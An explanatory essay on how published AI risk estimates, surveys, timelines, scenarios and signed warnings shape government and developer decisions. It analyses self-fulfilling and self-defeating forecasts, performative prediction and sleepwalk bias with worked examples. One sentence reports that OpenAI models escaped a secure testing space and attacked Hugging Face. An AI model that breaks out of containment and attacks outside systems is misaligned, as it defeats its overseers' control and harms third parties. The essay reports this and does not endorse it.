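# How published AI risk estimates change what developers and governments do

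## Published AI risk estimates and the people who act on them

A published AI risk estimate is any public statement of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, when it might do so, or how. Such estimates come as percentages, dates, stories about the future and open letters. The companies that build AI and the governments that could regulate it read these estimates, and their decisions affect whether a catastrophe happens. Publishing an estimate may therefore raise or lower the risk.

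In September 2026, one such estimate reached the US president within about two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10 per cent within the next decade". That Thursday, Donald Trump said he had no such concern, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). He was worried instead about the position the United States would be in if it failed to win the AI competition, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). He had already told reporters the Friday before the warning that the contest was between China and the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*.

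### Four kinds of estimate

Hubinger's figure is the simplest kind of estimate, a probability that all humans will die within a decade. Readers need both the outcome and the period to make sense of the number. According to 钛媒体's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, he regards present models as low-risk and fears superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field, reached through AI systems that improve themselves. The figure is therefore mostly about AI that nobody has built yet, so decisions made now could still change it.

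Other well-known estimates cover slightly different outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that AI turns out catastrophic, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. A civilisational catastrophe need not kill everyone, so Amodei's range neither confirms nor contradicts Hubinger's. Amodei is also unusual among estimators because he runs a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models, so he can act on his own estimate even if nobody publishes it.

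The usual reference for the views of AI researchers in general is still an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered one wording of a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, which suggests that a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question and compared their answers with the researchers'.

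Risk estimates depend heavily on who answers. Before the discussion began at a public event at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to self-selection, which seems right because people who expect no danger from AI have little reason to attend.

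Survey results also depend on the question asked. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which is a preference rather than a probability estimate. A team in London asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worries them most about AI. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) gives the answer "our survey suggests not". This conflicts with the 2023 survey less than it appears to, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still name something else as the main worry. A minister's impression of what "the experts" believe may depend on which of these surveys the minister reads.

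*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports conditional forecasts, which are estimates that specify how people are assumed to respond to the risks. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks under two scenarios. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, and five that chance with pragmatic mitigations in place. The experts' threshold for catastrophe was far lower than extinction. It included a loss of more than 100 billion dollars, which single hurricanes have caused.

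The second kind of estimate is a timeline, which gives a date or range of dates by which AI reaches some level of ability. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable intellectual work. Grace and colleagues asked about a more demanding milestone, machines that outperform people at every task, and the median respondent gave even odds of it by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trust the direction of that shift much more than the year. They note that a change of wording can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, and the date in the same survey for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, is 2116. Central estimates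 from prediction markets and from models based on computing power are in the 2030s. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of a group of forecasters, many of them early in AI careers, expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030. Three-quarters also gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad result such as extinction.

A scenario, the third kind, tells a dated story of how events might go. The current example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to hold back, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation it considers plausible enough to aim for, not as a prediction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes some of the story, including a verified deal between the two countries, a decade of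 work on alignment, and only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Scenarios are less precise about likelihood, but they give readers a mechanism, named actors and points at which somebody could have chosen otherwise.

The fourth kind, the signed warning, often contains no number. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. By early August it had 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Outsiders could read most of such a letter's claims about AI elsewhere, but the signatures are evidence of who believes them. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge"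 of a possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that each person knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on, which matters when nobody wants to be the only one to slow down.

### From publication to outcome

An estimate changes the outcome it estimates only if someone publishes it, a reader comes to believe it, the belief changes a decision, and the decision changes the outcome. A change caused in this way is called a reflexive effect.

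Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation of how fast computer chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then built its planning roadmaps around it, and firms invested to keep up because they expected their rivals to. Moore said in 1996 that it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A separate worry is that AI models trained on texts about dangerous AI may imitate what they read, but this concerns the behaviour of the models, not that of developers or governments.

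Financial markets can react to a published scenario within days. Early in 2026 the research firm Citrini published a scenario set in 2028, in which AI agents disrupt the whole economy and share prices fall. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 157 Burn the Boats* that the scenario seems to have scared investors enough to move the stock market directly, although he thought most stocks other than those of credit card companies had recovered. Investors who read the scenario could change prices by trading, whereas an estimate of extinction risk has to go through many more steps before it changes what developers or governments do.

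Many estimates probably have no effect because nobody in a position to act reads them. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's previous scenario, is an exception because US Vice President Vance read it. Other estimates reach people who don't believe them. Trump rejected the danger outright, and critics who want faster AI development dismissed the premise of *AI 2040* as the work of "doomers", as Semafor reported.

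Decision-makers may also believe a forecast without acting on it. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast rarely shows how a decision would affect the result. An official who accepts a 20% chance of some event still does not know whether a given policy would lower it to 10% or leave it at 20%. The experts' ratings come closer to being usable because they include one set with mitigations and one without.

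Some readers believe published risk estimates but have little power to act on them. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), while their president opposed slowing it because of China. Voters can punish a government at elections but cannot delay a training run. AI company staff are closer to those decisions, but in some ways they are no freer to act. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledge that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He can order a delay at his own company, but it may do little to reduce the overall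 risk if other developers carry on.

These losses add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that half the relevant officials see an estimate, a fifth of those believe it, and a tenth of the believers have the authority to act. Then one official in a hundred acts. This average is a poor guide to an estimate's effect, however, because so few people have authority over AI. A scenario that persuades one head of government has a large effect, even if a million other readers are unmoved.

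Tracing a belief back to a publication is hard. The warnings of September 2026 followed news that OpenAI models had escaped a secure testing space and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so a senator who became alarmed that month might have become alarmed without the warnings. To credit or blame an estimate, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened had nobody published it.

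### Three messages in one text

Most warnings about AI claim that advanced AI is possible soon, that it is dangerous, and that others are building it. *Pacing the Frontier* makes all three claims in a few sentences. Each claim can lead a reader either to build faster or to hold back, so even a reader who believes the whole warning may not do what its writer hoped.

| Claim | As the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* put it | A reader who speeds up | A reader who holds back |
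|---|---|---|---|
| Possible soon | Leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research | An investor backs a new AI company | A regulator starts writing rules now instead of in five years |
| Dangerous | Capabilities may outrun our ability to understand or control the systems | A developer that trusts itself more than its rivals tries to get there first | A developer delays a release; a government requires tests |
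| Others are building it | Companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone | A government pays for its own side to win | Governments negotiate a limit that binds everyone |

The timing claim in a warning may be the easiest to underrate, since people who write warnings tend to treat it as background. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent, and so may accelerate development. By "optimistic" they mean that AGI comes early, not that it turns out well. A short timeline in a warning about extinction could therefore attract money much as it would in a sales pitch.

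A warning about AI can also be read as a reason to build it. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post, warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". He meant this as a reason to stop, but a defence ministry could read it as a description of something it needs before its adversary has it.

Readers disagree most visibly over the claim about rivals. Trump takes competition with China as a reason not to slow down. The AI Futures Project starts from the same rivalry but arrives at a treaty, and the employees who signed in July cite competitive pressure as their reason for wanting governments involved. The American public ranks these concerns differently from Trump. In a poll that Ortutay and Sanders cite, about eight in ten adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than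 half said the same about competing with China.

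## Self-fulfilling and self-defeating estimates

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) gave a name to one kind of reflexive effect. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In his main example, an imaginary bank in 1932 is sound and holds much of its money in liquid form. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank collapses. He also gave the example of two nations that believe war between them is inevitable and keep arming against each other, which helps to bring the war about. He thought such prophecies occurred only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

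Merton mentioned the opposite case only in a footnote. He used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a prediction that fails to come true because it changes people's behaviour. The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, Oedipus's parents abandon him because of a prophecy that he will kill his father, so he does not recognise his father when they meet, and kills him. According to *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023), Popper's term refers to the effects of any prediction that influences its own outcome, so it covers both of Merton's cases.

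Merton's definition suits statements that are either true or false, such as "the bank is insolvent", so it needs adjusting for probabilities. Let q be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody publishes the estimate, and r the probability if somebody does. The estimate is self-fulfilling if r is greater than q and self-defeating if r is less than q. Either kind of estimate can be inaccurate, because this test compares r with q and not with the published number. If the risk is 10% without publication and a published estimate of 40% raises it to 20%, the estimate is self-fulfilling but still twice the actual risk. A published estimate of 1% that makes officials complacent, and so raises the risk from 10% to 15%, is also self-fulfilling, although it moves the actual risk further from the estimate.

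King and Mertens, a philosopher of information and a medical ethicist, list four elements of a self-fulfilling prediction, which closely follow the chain from publication through belief and decision to outcome. First, somebody treats the prediction as credible. Second, somebody relies on it for an action or a further inference. Third, the system it describes is sensitive to that use. Fourth, the predicted outcome happens as a result. If the fourth element is missing, the prediction may still have affected the outcome, or even prevented what was predicted.

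King and Mertens point out that a prediction's credibility need not rest on evidence. People may rely on a prediction because of the predictor's reputation, because others rely on it, or because they need a prediction and this one is available. The last reason probably applies to much of AI forecasting, where officials who want an estimate have few to choose from.

The third element takes two forms, because a prediction can change either how an outcome is measured or the outcome itself. In predictive policing, software marks an area as a likely crime "hotspot" and the police send extra patrols there. The patrols record more offences, so the area's official crime rate rises even if the residents behave exactly as before. King and Mertens call this effect on measurement interpretive sensitivity. If the patrols drive offenders elsewhere, the prediction has changed the amount of crime in the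 area, and an independent measure would show that the hotspot forecast was self-defeating. A forecast of human extinction can't come true through interpretation, but a forecast of AGI can, since a company that has long promised AGI by a certain year could apply the word to whatever it has built by then.

### Predictions that would have come true anyway

A correct prediction that people acted on may still have made no difference to the outcome. King and Mertens give the example of a teacher who expects a student to do well and sets harder exercises, which lead the student to succeed. They call the prediction transformative if the student would otherwise have failed, and merely operative if the student would have found some other source of motivation and succeeded anyway. In another case, a student's work is excellent by any standard. Her teacher, who also expects her to do well, would have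 marked a weaker essay generously but never needs to. King and Mertens call this prediction self-securing and do not count it as self-fulfilling.

Comparing r with q is a stricter test than King and Mertens's definition. By this test, an operative prediction has no reflexive effect, however much people did in response, because it leaves the outcome as likely as it was and r equals q. The stricter test seems right for judging whether publication made the world more dangerous. It is also harder to apply, as King and Mertens acknowledge, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the prediction.

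*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011), a review of the evidence in sociology, uses the same kind of test. A belief is self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have produced a different outcome. If the student would have succeeded whatever the teacher believed, the teacher's belief merely reflected the student's ability. The two cases look alike to the people involved, who see a belief followed by a matching outcome in both.

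Experiments can tell the two apart by assigning beliefs at random. In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the pupils of an elementary school a test and told the teachers that about a fifth of the pupils were about to "bloom" intellectually. They had picked these pupils at random. Eight months later, these pupils had gained significantly more on an IQ test than the rest. King and Mertens cite later reviewers who warn against overstating the size of such effects. Biggs thinks experiments tend to understate the power of belief, because subjects expect researchers to trick them. In one caffeine study, researchers gave people a placebo and told them it was a placebo, but a third of them believed they had taken caffeine.

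Researchers can't assign AI risk estimates to governments at random, so it is hard to tell whether an estimate changed a decision. Economic historians face a similar problem with bank runs. They treat panic as a plausible cause of a bank's failure only if the bank's finances and outside shocks were not enough to predict it. This method can mislead if researchers overlook other causes, and decisions about AI have many possible causes.

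Moore's law, which Gordon Moore called self-fulfilling, worked as a shared target. Sarma and colleagues describe how chip makers, investors and governments could all plan around the same rate of progress once the Semiconductor Industry Association had made the law the baseline for its 1994 roadmap. A firm only had to believe that its competitors would keep to the law, whether or not it thought the law was true of nature, and by Moore's account everyone in the industry knew this.

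That awareness makes Moore's law an unusual member of the class. Biggs requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening, as depositors do when they don't see that their own withdrawals are causing the bank to fail. Otherwise he would call it a self-enforcing convention, such as driving on the left in Britain. King and Mertens likewise argue that once everyone knows a prediction will come true only because they act on it, it is no longer a prediction but a means of producing the result. Moore's law was closer to a plan by either standard. It still passes the test of r and q if it made the industry's pace more likely. Moore's account supports this but cannot prove it, because chips would surely have improved without the law and nobody knows how fast.

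Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, show how a prediction can become more accurate without anyone improving it. In their laboratory study, people chose between taking box B alone and taking both boxes A and B. They were told that an AI system had predicted their choice, though no such system existed. Box A always held one dollar. Box B held three dollars if the prediction was that the person would take B alone, and nothing if it was that they would take both. The contents were fixed before the choice, so taking both always paid a dollar more. In the study's repeated version, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction and result after each. The announced prediction was always "B alone" for one group and always "both" for the other.

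These predictions never changed, but their accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, so an observer who saw only the results might have concluded that the system was learning. The whole increase came from the people who the "AI" always predicted would take both boxes. The share of them taking B alone fell steadily, to 30.6% in the last round, while the other group's behaviour hardly changed. Participants did not come to rate the system more highly. They put its accuracy at 57.6% on average throughout.

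Naito and Shirado describe the pattern as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but people may also have just learned which choice earned more. Those in the group that shifted found box B empty every time, so they earned nothing by taking it alone and a dollar by taking both. This would still be a reflexive effect, because the prediction had emptied the box, but it would have little to do with faith in AI. A group that found the box empty for some other reason would have separated the two explanations, but the repeated version had no such group. The study also concerns private choices over small sums, a very different situation from a government reading a risk estimate.

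The difficulty of noticing the mistake does carry over. King and Mertens call such mistakes "errors without error signals". When a prediction comes true, the people who trusted it are not surprised, so they have no reason to ask whether it caused the result. Merton made the same complaint about the bank in his example, where whoever spread the rumour could point to the collapse as proof.

### Estimates that stay correct after publication

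If publishing an estimate changes the outcome, it may be impossible to publish a correct one. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this was generally true of economic forecasts. In his view, a forecaster who allows for the public's reaction must publish a revised forecast, the public then reacts to the revision, and the corrections never end.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, each addressed whether a published prediction can still be right after people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, restate their answer using a response function, which gives the outcome each published prediction would cause. For a risk estimate, f(p) is the true probability of the catastrophe after someone publishes the estimate p. An estimate is consistent if p = f(p), meaning that it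 is still right after everyone has reacted to it. The 1954 result is that at least one consistent estimate exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the published number never makes the true probability jump.

The reason is visible on a graph with the published probability p on the horizontal axis and the true probability f(p) on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100%. The two probabilities are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of the response function f starts on or above this diagonal, because no true probability is below 0, and ends on or below it, because none is above 100%. If the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so if it changes continuously, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

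In an election, for example, supporters may not bother to vote if forecasters call their candidate nearly certain to win. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this with a formula in which extreme forecasts push the true probability towards 50%. If a candidate has a 90% chance before any forecast is published, publishing a forecast of p changes that chance to f(p) = 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w), where w = 4(p − 0.5)². Publishing 90% cuts the chance to about 64%, so the forecast is then about 26 points too high. A published forecast of about 78% would be accurate, because it already allows for the supporters who stay at home.

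The theorem allows more than one consistent estimate. Suppose that Merton's bank has a 2% chance of failing if depositors read a probability below 50%, and a 95% chance if they read 50% or higher. Then 2% and 95% are both consistent. The forecaster's choice between them largely determines whether the bank survives, and the forecast will look accurate either way.

This example also has a jump, but consistent estimates still exist. Continuity guarantees a consistent estimate but is not always necessary for one. The curve has to go from above the diagonal to below it, and only a downward jump can take it across without touching the diagonal. A consistent estimate may therefore not exist when some estimates provoke a sudden preventive response.

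### Three worked cases

Suppose that alarm about AI makes governments and companies hurry, so that publishing a risk estimate of p produces a true risk of f(p) = 0.05 + 0.8p. Publishing 0% then leads to a true risk of 5%, and publishing 100% leads to 85%. The only estimate that matches the true risk after publication is 25%, the solution to p = 0.05 + 0.8p. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* has a general model of this kind, in which the truth moves some fraction of the way from its original value towards the forecast. In this example, the original value is 25% and the fraction is 0.8.

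A forecaster who wrongly publishes 50% in this world raises the risk to 45%. The forecast is then only five points from the true risk, even though publishing it added twenty points to that risk. If the forecaster next publishes 45%, the true risk becomes 41%, and publishing 41% lowers it to 37.8%. The distance from 25% shrinks by a fifth each time, so repeated corrections converge on the consistent estimate.

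Now suppose that a government will act on a published risk of 20% or more and ignore anything lower. If it acts, the risk is 5%, and if it does nothing, the risk is 30%. No published number can then be correct, because the true risk is 30% after any estimate below 20% and 5% after any other. On the graph, the curve stays at 30% up to the threshold and then jumps down to 5%, so it never meets the diagonal. The most accurate estimate is just under 20%, which is about ten points too low, but publishing it leaves the country with six times the risk that publishing 20% would.

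One solution is to publish a pair of conditional forecasts, here 30% without action and 5% with it. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues for such pairs. One reader commented that the original problem was overstated, repeating the 1954 argument that most responses are continuous and so have a consistent estimate. The reader allowed for exceptions, such as a friend who tries to thwart your prediction of their half-marathon time.

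A forecaster can also avoid the problem by choosing the forecast partly by chance. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who randomises can always achieve calibration, however sharply the response jumps. Calibration means that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. In the threshold case, the forecaster could publish 19.99% six times in ten and 20% the other four. The average true risk would be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, which is 20%. An auditor who groups both numbers as "about 20%" would find the forecasts calibrated, but one who separates them would find that the true risk was 30% after the first and 5% after the second. Perdomo's guarantee likewise covers only a set of checks chosen in advance. It also depends on many repeated forecasts, so it offers little to someone estimating a catastrophe that can happen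 only once.

Forecasters seldom know a government's threshold exactly, and this changes the problem. Suppose that the threshold could be anywhere between 10% and 30%, with every value equally likely. The chance that the government acts then rises evenly from 0 at a published risk of 10% to 1 at a published risk of 30%. Between those points it is 5p − 0.5, and action still cuts the risk by 25 points, so

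f(p) = 0.30 − 0.25(5p − 0.5) = 0.425 − 1.25p.

Setting this equal to p gives 2.25p = 0.425, so the consistent estimate is about 18.9%, at which the government has a 44% chance of acting. Someone who knew the true threshold would put the risk at either 5% or 30%. The right estimate for someone who doesn't know it is the average of those two figures weighted by their probabilities, which is 18.9%.

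A consistent estimate therefore exists here, but a forecaster who keeps republishing the latest true risk will never settle on it. If the forecaster first publishes 20%, the true risk becomes 17.5%. Publishing 17.5% makes the government less likely to act, and the risk rises to 20.6%. The next figures are 16.7%, 21.6%, 15.5% and 23.1%. Because the slope is −1.25, each new estimate lands on the other side of 18.9% and a quarter further from it than the last. After a dozen rounds, the estimates alternate permanently between 30%, at which the government is certain to act, and 5%, at which it is certain not to.

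The philosopher Roger Buck took Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem to mean that a correct public prediction is possible if the sequence of such corrected forecasts converges. They called this reading a "tempting mistake" in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). In the case above, the sequence diverges, but a correct prediction still exists. A forecaster who knows f can calculate that prediction, 18.9%, and publish it without any revisions. A forecaster who does not know f might do better to move only halfway to the corrected figure at each revision. Starting from 20%, this gives 18.75% and then 18.9%, because averaging the old and corrected figures cancels most of the overshoot.

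The main difficulty is knowing f. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster must know every relevant part of the system, including how far the audience will believe the forecast. In the example, if the government were only half as likely to act at every published level, the consistent estimate would rise from 18.9% to 22.3%, and repeated correction would start to work because the slope would be −0.625.

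Palacio-Vera also shows that whether a public prediction can be correct depends on how people respond to one another. He calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits", and those who do the same "trackers". Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In his model, if enough people are hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people will believe it. Among trackers, it depends on the forecast's credibility, since a forecast that everyone believes can come true even when no correct private forecast was available. Developers who would race only if their rivals did are trackers.

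*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the sociologist Richard Henshel thought the theorem would rarely apply to real societies, because he considered continuous responses so unlike social life. Single decisions do change abruptly, because a government either passes a law or does not. But uncertainty about the decision can make the probability change smoothly, as it did when the threshold became unknown, so the objection seems weaker for probability estimates than for yes-or-no predictions. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) raised a different problem. In a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

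### Stable forecasts and best forecasts

Machine-learning researchers also encountered this problem. They usually assume that their model doesn't affect the data it predicts. That assumption fails for a navigation app, because telling drivers that a road is clear can fill it with traffic. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues proposed a framework called performative prediction, in which the model can change the data. The framework distinguishes two standards that are equivalent when predictions have no influence.

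A forecast is performatively stable if, once people have reacted to it, no other forecast would fit the resulting world better. Consistent estimates are stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, because nothing the forecaster observes afterwards contradicts them. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when each candidate is judged in the world it would create. Optimality is much harder to check than stability, because one cannot tell from the data what would have happened under another forecast.

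Perdomo and colleagues also studied repeated retraining, the machine-learning version of republishing the latest true risk. They showed that it settles on a stable forecast if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the shape of the error measure. For a single published probability and squared error, the condition is that the slope of f stays between −1 and 1, which is why correction worked with a slope of 0.8 and failed with one of −1.25.

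The three cases show how far apart stable and optimal forecasts can be. A forecast's squared error is the square of the difference between the published probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. The expected value of this error is the square of the gap between p and f(p), plus f(p) × (1 − f(p)), which measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster can reduce the expected error by closing the gap or by pushing the world into a state that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering.

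| Response to publication | Consistent estimate | Its expected squared error | Estimate with the smallest expected squared error | True risk after that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rises with the estimate | 25% | 0.188 | 0% (error 0.050) | 5% |
| Government acts at 20% | None | None | 20% (error 0.070) | 5% |
| Chance of action rises evenly | 18.9% | 0.153 | 30% (error 0.110) | 5% |

In every row, the estimate that scores best is one its publisher would know to be false. When the chance of action rises evenly with the published estimate, publishing 30% makes the true risk 5%. That estimate is 25 points too high, but its expected error is smaller than that of the honest estimate, 18.9%, because the outcome is easier to predict when a catastrophe is unlikely. Under the usual scoring formulas, an honest forecast is sure to have the best expected score only if the forecast cannot affect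 the outcome.

Steering makes the world safer in all three rows, but this isn't guaranteed. In the first case, announcing a 100% risk would raise the true risk to 85%, yet its expected error of 0.150 is also lower than that of the consistent 25% estimate. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy and had to choose between those two estimates would publish 100%, even though doing so would make the true risk more than three times as high.

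Consistency does not guarantee accuracy either. Perdomo shows that a forecast can pass every reasonable test of calibration and still have the largest error of any available forecast. The extreme case is an event whose probability always becomes whatever the forecaster publishes. A forecast of 50% is then consistent but leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, whereas a forecast of 0% or 100% would be certain to come true. Those two are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Perdomo notes that the error measure can be replaced by one that rewards a particular outcome, such as the catastrophe not happening. If the chance of government action rises evenly with the forecast, all forecasts of 30% or more score equally well under that measure, because the government is certain to act at those levels.

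All these calculations hold the response function fixed. If officials learned that a forecaster chose estimates for their effect, they would probably discount the forecaster's next estimate, and a published 30% would no longer guarantee action. King and Mertens similarly argue that people who set out to fulfil their own predictions can succeed only while somebody else mistakes the prediction for an ordinary one.

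## Predictions, warnings and disasters that were averted

A published risk estimate can be a prediction, which is the chance of an outcome all things considered, including whatever people will do to prevent it, or a warning, which is the chance if nobody acts. Evan Hubinger's statement that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade could be either.

A warning, which gives the risk if nobody adopts new safeguards, can be much higher than a prediction, which accounts for the chance that somebody will. Suppose the risk is 25% without new safeguards and 5% with them, and there is a 75% chance that somebody adopts them. The warning is 25%, but the prediction is 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5%, or 10%. If 10% were instead the warning, and safeguards with the same chance of adoption would cut the risk to 2%, the prediction would be 4%. A reader who sees only "10%" can't tell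 whether it is a prediction or a warning.

Authors don't always distinguish between a forecast and an estimate that assumes no new policy. An author whom critics call too gloomy can reply that the figure assumed no new policy, then go back to quoting it as a plain forecast. Authors also have a motive to leave the distinction vague. Climate scientists tend to sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers, according to *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*. If they publicly counted on society to cut emissions, they might calm the fears that are driving the cuts.

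### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that forecasts of disaster are often too pessimistic because they treat people as sleepwalkers. His argument has four steps:

1. People who see a disaster coming often work hard to prevent it.
2. Forecasters tend to leave that work out. Extending a trend is easier than reasoning about how people will change it, and forecasters confuse predictions with warnings.
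3. Their figures are therefore too high as predictions.
4. People who estimate existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) may have the same habit, so their figures may be too high too.

Schubert's examples of self-defeating predictions include Marx's prediction of revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and warnings about the Y2K computer bug. He sees such cases as one reason to worry somewhat less, though other reasons could outweigh it. He also warns against relaxing, because optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too.

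*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI and cites President Biden's executive order on AI safety as a clear sign that society would take the danger seriously. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so forecasters who count on a response also need to consider whether it will last.

Covid-19 counts against the claim that people act on disasters they see coming. The philosopher Maarten Boudry recalls that a 2007 study called coronaviruses in bats a "time bomb", and that Bill Gates said in 2015 that the world was not ready for the next pandemic. China's live animal markets stayed open after the SARS coronavirus outbreak of 2002–4, although even undergraduate textbooks mentioned that it might recur, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Never again will we make Covid-19 a warning shot or a dud* (2020).

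Once the pandemic arrived, people reacted more strongly than many had expected. *Coronavirus as a test run for X-risks* (2020) collects predictions, some by government scientists, that were too pessimistic about whether governments would intervene and whether the public would comply. Covid is therefore evidence for Schubert's view of how people react to disasters, though it counts against his view of how they prepare. The strong reaction is only limited reassurance about existential risk, because reacting late works only if people are still able to act after the early stages of a disaster.

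Readers of Schubert's essay offered more counterexamples, including the First World War, which diplomats had over a month to prevent. Schubert replied that he had never denied that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and that his claim was about how often forecasters expect this compared with how often it happens. One reader pointed out that testing the claim would require a representative sample of past warnings. Nobody in the discussion had one, and the disasters that come to mind may not be representative. No sample of past warnings can include one that was followed by human extinction.

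Schubert then added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- The people who would have to act can't easily see whether it is coming.
- They can see it, but more immediate concerns crowd it out.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Conflict is plainly a factor in AI, given the rivalry between the United States and China and the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Schubert lists AGI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. The speed of AI progress is more contentious. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes the view that this progress has strict "speed limits". If the paper is right, governments may have much less time to react than they had with Covid.

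The other weak point is that some forecasters explicitly include the response that they are assumed to leave out. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, as reported in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). In his book *The Precipice*, Ord says this figure already allows for the efforts people will probably make, and that it would have been much higher had he assumed business as usual. Anyone who lowered it to correct for sleepwalk bias would be counting those efforts twice. The survey by Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers for a plain probability, so those who took the question literally had already allowed for a response. Schubert accepted in 2016 that people who study existential risk might have overcome the bias, or even overcorrected for it, but in a later comment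 he still saw an element of it in the AI debate.

### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can remove the ambiguity by publishing two conditional forecasts, one that assumes a response and one that assumes none. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this would also clear up some of the disagreement about AI. People who have thought about AI risk for years still give very different estimates, perhaps partly because they assume different responses from companies and governments without saying so.

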